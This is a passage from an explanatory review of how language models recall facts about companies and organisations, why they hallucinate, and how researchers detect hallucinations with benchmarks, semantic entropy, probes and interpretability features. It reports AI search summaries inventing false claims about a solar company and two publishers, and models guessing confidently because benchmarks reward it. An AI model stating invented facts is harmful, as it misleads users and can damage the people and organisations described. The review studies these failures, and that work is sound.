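What a model has learned about a company may also affect whether it recommends the shares. Shah and colleagues had GPT-4o recall the revenues of 2,751 companies, forecast the next figure, and then answer "buy", "sell" or "don't know" for the shares. For each tenfold increase in market value, the odds of a "buy" rose by about 8% and the odds of a "don't know" fell by about 6%. These effects are small and come from a single year. The researchers did not compare the recommendations with the shares' later performance, so the preference for large companies may not have been a mistake.

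Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, designed a more direct test. They took passages about financial performance from the results that Tokyo-listed companies published between 2019 and 2023. Seven models rated these from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with the company's name in the prompt and once without. The researchers define company-specific bias as:

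β = s_b − s_u

Here s_b is the rating with the name and s_u is the rating without it. If a model rates a passage 3 without the name and 4 with it, β is 1. The description of the company's performance is the same both times, so a consistent difference should come from what the model associates with the name. Nakagawa and colleagues also worked out that share prices could move in either direction if many investors relied on biased models.

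The test could underestimate the bias because a model might recognise a company from details in the passage. One example passage, from Nissan, reports annual sales of 3,442 thousand vehicles, which might be enough to identify the company. Including invented company names would also help, because adding any name might change the rating.

Someone could run the same test on a charity, using a paragraph from its annual report. For the Tarnbeck Reading Trust, β should be close to zero if the model has learned nothing about the trust, unless the words "Reading Trust" affect the result. A consistently positive β would suggest the model has favourable associations with the name. It would not show whether those came from text written by parents, by journalists or for the trust's own website.

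### Accuracy and abstention in newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models that Shah and colleagues tested. On a smaller set of 8,600 questions in the same study, GPT-4.5 was about as accurate as GPT-4o but hallucinated less about the most recent years, which was an early sign of how models would improve.

A model can become more reliable by knowing more or by abstaining (declining to answer) more often when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures the two separately. Its benchmark *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, covers business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the benchmark has 3,000 questions, which models answer in their own words without tools.

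Accuracy on this test is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partially or refused to answer. The yearly rate in the revenue study uses the same kind of denominator. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

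Models have improved a lot by this measure. When the test first came out, the leading models scored slightly above zero, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Less than a year later, Artificial Analysis listed a top score of 44, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best accuracy had reached 67%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, up from 56% on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores can't be compared with the older ones.

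Some of the improvement comes from models declining to answer more often. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy rose by only 4 percentage points, while the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, with the rest being questions it declined to answer.

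Two models near the top of the October version differ mainly in how often they abstain. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered more than a third. Claude seems to have learned more facts, but about 93% of Gemini's full answers were right, compared with about 76% of Claude's.

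The more cautious model may be the better choice for someone who wants facts about a company. Caution does not help someone who wants to infer what was in the corpus, because a cautious model may decline questions it could have answered correctly.

In all these tests, researchers choose the questions. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, instead had models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a random sample of the claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. These sources supported 68.4% of the sampled claims, contradicted about 1%, and could not settle 30.5%. The unsettled claims could be obscure truths or inventions. Most claims about an organisation as small as the trust would probably be unsettled too, since there would be little independent text to check them against.

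### Companies in 15 stock markets

*When RAG Fails to Equalize* (Havaldar and Santus, 2026) tested six models on 2,135 companies from 15 stock indices, from the S&P 500 in the United States to the main index in Ghana. The multiple-choice questions covered each company's headquarters, founding year, industry and key people, with answers taken from Wikipedia. Each question had four options and no "I don't know", so a model could score about 25% by guessing.

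Closed-book accuracy varied widely between markets and was highest in large, mainly English-speaking ones. Havaldar and Santus grouped the markets by how well each model did. GPT-5's accuracy across these groups ranged from about 58% to 98% on questions about key people, but only from 93% to 100% on founding years. The older Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 52% to 88% on founding years. A strong model may therefore know when nearly all of these companies were founded, but how well it knows who runs them still depends heavily on the country.

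Within each market, models tended to answer more accurately about companies with higher revenue, but revenue did not fully explain the differences between markets. Havaldar and Santus attribute those differences to unequal exposure, which they did not measure. Language could also contribute, since the questions were in English and much of the writing about a Chilean company is in Spanish. The exact scores call for some caution, because GPT-5 did worse than the smaller GPT-5 mini in one overall comparison and the researchers could not find out why.

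In a further test, adding the opening paragraph of a company's Wikipedia article to the prompt generally improved accuracy, but accuracy tended to remain lower for companies in markets where the models had done badly without it.

Next, they took a paragraph about a different company and replaced its name with that of the company in the question. One example described Apple as a pharmaceutical and medical technology corporation based in New Brunswick, New Jersey, which is a description of Johnson & Johnson. GPT-5 then got wrong about 60 to 70% of the founding years it had previously got right. Claude Sonnet 4 got wrong about 85 to 95% of the industries it had previously got right. The prompt did tell the models to use the text "if helpful". Following a supplied document is often sensible because it may be more recent than the training data, but a company's founding year doesn't change. These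 paragraphs were deliberately misleading, though a real search can cause a similar problem by returning a page about another company with a similar name.

### False claims with links to real pages

A search-based answer can also make a false claim that appears on none of the pages it cites. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, sued Google for defamation in March 2025, alleging that this happened in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above Google's search results. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had seen in Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company.

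A Munich court has ruled on a similar dispute. Two publishers recorded false statements about themselves in AI Overviews on 20 January 2026 and notified Google on 2 February, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. The court issued an injunction on 28 May. It noted that the cited sources did not support the statements, and held Google liable because the summaries were Google's own new statements, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*. The court rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the answers themselves.

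The injunction took effect immediately. Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

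## Why does a model answer fluently when it knows little?

PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, a film and television industry body. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports how three chatbots answered when asked what the letters stood for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude named an investment fund and the stock exchange where it supposedly trades.

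All three answers are wrong, but each is the right kind of phrase, and two fit the letters. A model can learn what an expanded abbreviation looks like from many examples across its corpus, but it can learn what PGGB stands for only from pages that spell it out. Similarly, it can write a fluent paragraph about the Tarnbeck Reading Trust without having been trained on any text about the trust.

This also affects where in a sentence errors fall. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) divided 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into short units and labelled each as hallucinated or not. The hallucination rate was 9% in the first six words of a sentence, 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six words. The rate for numbers was also 36%. This is probably because sentences tend to open with the subject, which the user has supplied, and end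 with new information. The biographies came from an early version of ChatGPT, so the rates are probably too high for current models. But an invented sentence about the trust would still probably start correctly and then give the wrong year or founder's name.

### Errors from an error-free corpus

Models repeat some false statements from the web, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) showed that pretraining would lead to false statements even if everything in the corpus were true.

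Their proof compares producing statements with sorting them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can sort the pile, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and a researcher can count those above a cut-off as "true". Kalai and colleagues proved that:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's statements that are false. |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible false ones, so |V| / |E| is small when plausible false statements far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A model is calibrated, roughly, when its probabilities match how often things are true.

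A model can easily tell correct spelling from incorrect spelling, since its corpus shows the correct spelling of common words over and over. But if the corpus never gave the year a trust started, the model can do no better than a coin toss at telling whether "the trust started in 1998" or "the trust started in 1991" is correct, so it will be wrong 50% of the time. The same model can therefore write with almost perfect grammar while giving dates that are almost random.

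### Facts that appear once

To turn this into an overall error rate, we need to know how often the model makes statements about facts missing from its corpus. Kalai and Vempala showed how to estimate this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), using Alan Turing's method of counting the things that appear exactly once in a sample.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements about small organisations, each giving one fact, such as a founding year, and 200 of them give a fact that no other statement gives. If we draw one more statement from the same kind of source, the probability that its fact is not already in the corpus is about 20%. The new statement is the last of 1,001, and its fact is new if it appears only once among them. Any of the statements could equally well have come last, so the probability is about the share of statements whose fact appears once, which is 200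 / 1,000.

A pretrained model imitates the mix of text it was trained on, so about a fifth of the time it will produce a statement about a fact it has had no chance to learn. If there are 100 possible starting years, a random guess is wrong 99% of the time, so we should expect about 20% of the model's statements of this kind to be false.

The 200 one-off facts matter because their number indicates how many other facts are missing. The model may still get some or all of the 200 right, because it may have memorised them.

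The rate also depends on the 1,000 being statements, not different facts. If the corpus stated 200 facts once and 800 facts five times each, it would contain 4,200 statements and the rate would be only 4.8%. Kalai and colleagues blur this distinction when they summarise the result as a 20% error rate if 20% of facts appear once.

The theorem itself has some correction terms:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

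Here s is the share of one-off statements, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of statements. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. With s at 20%, 99 wrong years for every organisation and perfect calibration (δ = 0), it gives:

| Statements in the corpus | Sample-size correction | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 242 percentage points | none |
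| 1 million | 12 percentage points | 6% |
| 100 million | 1.5 percentage points | 17% |

So for 1,000 statements, 20% is a sensible estimate, but the theorem guarantees nothing. It becomes informative only at roughly the scale of a real corpus. It is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions, because they have only one wrong answer, which makes 2/m equal to 2.

### How well the theory fits real models

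The theorem assumes that facts are arbitrary, so nothing else in the corpus helps to predict them. This is roughly true of a charity's starting year, though a model can guess somewhat better than at random. The theorem also assumes that every training statement is true, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about facts in the same proportions as the corpus mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher where the last three assumptions fail.

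The most important assumption is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes a model towards a weak form of calibration, because if its probabilities were consistently too high or too low, a simple rescaling would reduce the loss. Consistent with this, OpenAI's tests found that the pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

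A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it has a large δ, so it is consistent with the theorem. The theorem therefore does not show that chatbots must hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for a general audience, also states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework Kalai and Vempala introduced in 2023 has no notion of truth. A "fact" is anything that the source of the documents could contain, and anything else is a hallucination. If the local newspaper wrongly reported that the trust had closed, a model that repeated this would not be hallucinating in this sense. The definition therefore suits someone who wants to know about the corpus better than someone who wants to know about the trust.

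*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the theory empirically, and according to Kalai and colleagues, the results largely support the link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination. References to books and articles fit the theory less well. Publishers, authors and other scholars all repeat them, so relatively few should appear only once in the training data, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues reply that the theorem gives a minimum rate of hallucination, and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

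This seems right, but it limits how much the theory explains. The nanochat results showed that a model can also fail on facts that were in its training data. For a small charity, facts that were in the corpus but that the model did not learn may cause as many errors as facts that were never there.

### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this.

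Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of guessing the trust's starting year. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess then earns 0.1 points on average, and abstention earns 0. The guess is better however small the chance of being right. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the guess earns:

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6

Abstention still earns 0, so it is now much the better choice. In general, if a wrong answer costs L points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above L / (1 + L). For a penalty of 3, that is 75%. (The 2025 version of the paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which does not match its own formula. The 2026 version has 3.)

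Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a response that does not help the user, which could include "I don't know", and a 5 or 6 for a fair response that contains hallucinations.

Two OpenAI models show what this does to a ranking. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues got these results:

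| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but nearly four in five of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with a little over half of GPT-5-mini's. If each wrong answer lost a point, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 points per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −56.2.

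It is harder to say how much of real models' guessing comes from these incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. Developers also set their own training rewards and need not maximise accuracy on public tests. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, for example, even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy score. GPT-6 Astra's lower hallucination rate, described in the previous section, also came mostly from abstaining more. Developers can evidently train models to abstain more, and leaderboards that subtract points for errors give them a reason to.

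### Features for known and unknown names

To abstain when it should, a model needs some internal signal that it lacks the answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

A model processes each token through a series of layers, and its state after each layer is a long list of numbers, x. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite such a list as a sum of a few patterns chosen from a large dictionary:

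x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed pattern, usually called a feature, and each a is how active that feature is at the moment. Most of the a's are zero, and b is a constant. Many features are active only on text about a recognisable subject, which makes them easier to interpret than the raw numbers.

Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and tested what Gemma could state about each. They counted an entity as "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They then recorded which features were active on the last token of each name. A feature's score was the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones, so a feature active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown names would score 0.75. For features that mark unknown entities, they reversed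 the subtraction.

To find features that did not depend on the type of entity, the researchers ranked each feature by its worst score across the four types. The best ones were in the middle layers. One "known" feature was active on *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and one "unknown" feature was active on the non-existent "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the "unknown" features were active more often on these songs and the "known" features less often.

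This shows only that the features go along with knowledge. To test whether they affect behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of a feature to the model's state while it processed a question (x + αd) and watched what changed. They used the chat version of Gemma and 100 questions about unknown entities:

- When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the 2-billion-parameter model declined almost every question. In another example, the same change made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player.
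- When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce the "unknown" feature, it declined far fewer questions.
- When they strengthened the "known" feature, it declined slightly fewer questions. In one case it answered a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, after declining it in the unmodified state.

The changes to the model's state were about twice the state's normal magnitude. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

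The features seem to work partly by affecting recall. When the model answers a question about a player, some of its components copy information from the player's name to the place where the answer will appear. These components drew less on the name when the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature and more when they strengthened the "known" one.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features using autoencoders trained on the pretrained model, but the features also affected refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have connected refusals to a signal that pretraining had already created. Google has also said that Gemma 2 scored better on factuality when its post-training data included examples that encourage refusals.

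Asking a model whether it knows an entity may not reveal this signal. The researchers asked "Are you sure you know" followed by the name, and told the model to answer yes or no. Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Newer models may do better, but a chatbot's "yes, I'm familiar with the Tarnbeck Reading Trust" is weak evidence that it knows the organisation.

The signal would also be weak evidence about the corpus, because the researchers defined "known" by what the model could state. An organisation that appeared in twenty pages but left no usable facts in the weights would count as unknown. They did not include organisations among the four types, though the features may well extend to charities, given how varied those types are.

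### When a familiar name switches off the refusal

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku and reports a related mechanism. The model refuses by default because a group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks a question, and pushes it to say that it lacks information. If the question is about something familiar, "known entity" features become active and suppress the refusal.

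Claude correctly answered which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude said fairly consistently that he plays chess.

This mechanism can fail when Claude recognises a name but doesn't have the requested fact. The researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, Claude declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

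*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a small related experiment. The pretrained model's top prediction for completing "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" was golf, at 12.1%. Doubling the strength of features specific to Michael Jordan raised basketball from 3.4% to 12.5%, which made it the top prediction. The effect was modest, since basketball had a probability of 72.8% when the prompt used Jordan's own name. The experiment did not involve refusals, because a pretrained model just continues the text.

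The evidence on refusals is better, because Ferrando and colleagues and Anthropic found similar mechanisms in different models with different methods. But strengthening the "known" features reliably produced an invented answer in Claude, while it only slightly reduced refusals in Gemma. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. Both studies examined models that their developers have since replaced, and the newer models may use something more refined than recognising a name.

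If current chatbots still work roughly like this, their most misleading answers should be about organisations that are familiar but not thoroughly documented. A model asked who founded the Tarnbeck Reading Trust would probably decline to answer, because nothing about the name would suppress the refusal. If it were asked who chaired a famous charity in 1987, it might recognise the charity, lack the chair's name, and invent one. Shah and colleagues found that models gave more wrong revenue figures for larger companies, which would fit this explanation, although they did not examine the models' internal features.

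Questions about training data are an extreme case because the weights don't contain a count of the training pages about any organisation, however famous, or a breakdown of their tone. But a famous organisation's name may still be enough to stop the model from refusing to answer. The model can then give a plausible answer, because it can state many facts about the organisation and has learned which kinds of website usually write about such organisations.

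### What abstention costs

A model that abstains more will also withhold some answers it would have got right. Kalai and colleagues measured this by running GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA again, this time with an instruction to make its best guess:

| GPT-5-mini | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about guessing | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

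Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini withheld about a quarter of the correct answers it could have given (5.8 out of 21.8). But only about 9% of the extra answers it gave with the instruction were correct, so for most purposes it was right to decline those questions.

The cost varies between models. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple method of making four stronger models abstain. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the software replaced the answer with "I don't know" if they did not. The percentages of wrong answers below come from subtracting one published score from another, so they are approximate:

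| | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones, a worse trade-off, partly because it had fewer wrong answers to begin with. Every model's accuracy fell, so a developer who judged the method by accuracy would have rejected it.

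Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, so that a model can guess when a wrong answer carries no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Even without the double-checking, stating a rule equivalent to losing one point per error raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With stated penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, however, all four models scored below zero without the double-checking, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

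## How can researchers tell knowledge from plausible text?

### What it could mean to know a fact

A model can meet one standard for knowing a fact and fail others. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers that the Tarnbeck Reading Trust started in 1998. One researcher might count this as knowing the year. Another might require the same answer to ten differently worded questions. A third might ignore the answers and check whether the model's internal state distinguishes the right year from wrong ones.

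Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compared the way AI researchers use the word "know" with five definitions from philosophy. Many AI studies use a very weak standard, under which a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a single sentence about it. But a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" may still answer "Hamburg" when the sentence is phrased another way. The philosophers ask for more. Applied to the trust, their definitions come out roughly like this:

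| Philosopher | A model knows that the trust started in 1998 if... |
|---|---|
| Sartwell | this is true, and the model is confident of it and of everything that follows from it, with no contradictions |
| Nozick | this is true, the model is confident of it, and there is a justification |
| Williamson | the fact is in the model's store of knowledge (he treats knowledge as basic, so there is no further analysis) |
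| Zagzebski | this is true, and the model is confident of it only because of a process that aims at the truth |
| Austin | the model is probably right about this and about the relevant things that follow from it |

Fierro and colleagues tested some of these definitions on Llama 3 8B using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. Because of this contradiction, it fails Sartwell's definition, but it meets Austin's because most of what it would predict about platypuses is right.

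They also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and asked whether language models know things now. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Both groups were fairly favourable to Nozick's and Zagzebski's definitions of knowledge. Nozick's is the most relevant to questions about training data, because one possible justification is a training document that states the fact, though outsiders can rarely produce that document.

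Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, turned the difference between a weak standard and a strong one into a test. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and had 13 models answer every question about each fact eight times. The score for a question q is:

g(q) = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

A model "encodes" a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of two prompts that include the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact. It "knows" the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four ordinary questions. Two of these questions ask for the fact in reverse, such as "Which charity started in 1998?" if only one did.

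GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they had to answer without reasoning first. The gap between encoding and recall was largest for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth. But it recalled only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

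So a wrong answer is weak evidence that a fact is missing from the weights, and even weaker evidence that it is missing from the corpus. But the test may overstate what a model knows, because a hundred words of preceding text might help it guess, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that the text gave away. The test also covers only subjects with a Wikipedia page, and a charity with four staff probably doesn't have even a rarely visited one.

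### Rewording the question

The simplest test is to write several questions with the same meaning, ask each of them several times in new conversations, and count how often the answers agree. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, did this with 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. Overall accuracy changed only modestly from one wording to another, but in the worst cases a model was right under one wording and wrong under another on more than 23% of questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models given six wordings of multiple-choice questions chose two or more different answers to 15 to 30% of them.

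Calderon and colleagues, however, ran 104 statistical comparisons of two wordings and found no significant effect. This does not contradict the other results, because the tests compared overall distributions of scores. If a rewording makes a model get 100 questions wrong that it had got right, and the reverse for 100 others, the distribution hardly changes.

 

A chatbot may also change its answer by chance even when the wording stays the same, so researchers need to try each wording several times.

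A model can fail a rewording test because the questions differ in meaning. If the trust's volunteers began visiting schools in 1996 and it registered as a charity in 1998, "When did the trust start?" and "When did the trust become a charity?" have different right answers. A model can also pass by giving the same false year every time.

### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Another approach keeps the wording fixed and measures how much the answers vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed theirs to catch what they call confabulations: answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, so that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. It has three steps:

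1. Ask the model the same question several times. The researchers used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. "1998" and "It started in 1998" go in the same group.
3. Calculate the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are across the groups.

The formula is:

SE = − Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c. If the chatbot's probabilities are not available, the share of answers in each group works about as well.

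Suppose that seven of ten answers give 1998 as the trust's starting year, two give 1996 and one gives 2001. Then:

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. For ten answers, it ranges from zero, when all give the same year, to ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, when all give different years. Ten refusals also have an entropy of zero, so researchers need to count refusals separately.

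Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning.

The grouping can go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The software put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. The trust's two plausible dates would cause a related problem, because a model that has learned both might answer 1996 half the time and 1998 the other half. Its entropy would be 0.69, even though it has learned more about the trust than a model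 that always answers 1998.

### Falsehoods that pass the test

Now suppose a local newspaper misprinted the trust's starting year as 1989 and twenty websites copied it. Only the trust's own site has the correct year, 1998. A model trained on these pages will give 1989 a much higher probability than 1998. If it answers 1989 ten times out of ten, the entropy is zero, the same as for a model that reliably gives the right year. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not cover consistent errors learned from training data.

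*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors (0.5 is chance). Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so as models improve, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of their errors.

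Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may be one cause of self-consistent errors, but they did not test this. One of their results counts somewhat against it, because Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Developers train models on much the same web text, so we would expect more overlap if popular falsehoods were the main cause, though the Llama model is also much larger. Comparing two models can therefore help catch many consistent errors, but probably not a misprint that twenty websites copied.

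### Invented names as controls

Another weakness of repeated sampling is that a model might give a consistent answer without having learned anything about the trust. Perhaps the words "Reading Trust" are enough to make 1998 the most probable year. To check, a researcher can make up twenty similar names, search the web to make sure no such charities exist, and ask the model the same questions about each.

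If the model also answers 1998 for most of the invented charities, its answer about the real trust is very weak evidence of knowledge. The researcher should also check how consistent the answers are for each invented name. A model might always answer 1987 for one and 2004 for another because the names shift the probabilities. In that case, consistent answers about the real trust would not be evidence of knowledge either.

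This control is good at exposing answers that have little to do with the name in the question, but much worse at exposing errors that come from real associations with the name. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two people. A model with no information about someone called Brenda Johnston may complete "was born in the city of" with "Portland". It may also give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago instead of Honolulu, because "Obama" and "Chicago" so often appear together. The model would be less likely to answer "Chicago" for an invented politician, so the control would make the error about Obama look like knowledge.

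To count the two types, Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 sentences to complete. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed a wrong answer as driven by an association if it depended on the name more than right answers did on average. About 16% of the wrong answers met this test. These errors made up 1% of all answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of those about the most popular. Invented names should therefore work well as controls for a small charity and less well for a famous one.

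### Asking the model how confident it is

Asking the model whether it is sure is much quicker. Researchers can have it state its confidence as a percentage, or use a method called P(True), in which they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability it assigns to "true".

P(True) is somewhat informative. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, its average AUROC was 0.698, well below the 0.790 for semantic entropy, though it seemed to improve with model size. They also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and checked 150 claims from the biographies. Semantic entropy identified the false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

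Whatever led the model to an answer may also lead it to rate that answer as correct. If its weights strongly connect the trust with 1989, it will also rate "1989" as correct on a second pass. This fits the results of Tan and colleagues, where the AUROC of P(True) fell from 0.67–0.85 on varying errors to 0.53–0.75 on self-consistent ones.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's internal state. To train one on facts, they collect questions with known answers, run each question through the model with a right or a wrong answer attached, and record the model's internal state at the last token. The probe learns from these examples to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the researchers test it on new questions. For the trust, they would attach "1998" and then other years to the same question, and see which year the probe scores highest.

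Probes often beat methods that rely on the model's output. In *Inside-Out* (2025), the probe did better in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact tested. Its average advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a category for statements the model has no knowledge about, so the probe does not have to label everything true or false.

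But Cheang and colleagues found that probes trained on Llama to separate right answers from errors worked well only when the errors had little to do with the name in the question. The AUROCs were 0.91 to 0.93 for those errors and 0.58 to 0.69 for errors that came from associations with the name. The researchers conclude that the internal state mainly reflects whether the model is drawing on what it has learned about the subject. A probe for truth may be detecting that instead, and the features for known and unknown names in Gemma may be a signal of this kind.

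A probe can also succeed by picking up on the wording of its examples. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) checked for this in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, a study of whether a model takes an answer from its weights or from text in the prompt. Their probes scored up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text of the passages, without the model's internal state, still scored 0.65 to 0.67. The probes clearly detected more than wording, but the researchers needed this comparison to judge how much the wording contributed.

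### LUMOS: checking against the training corpus

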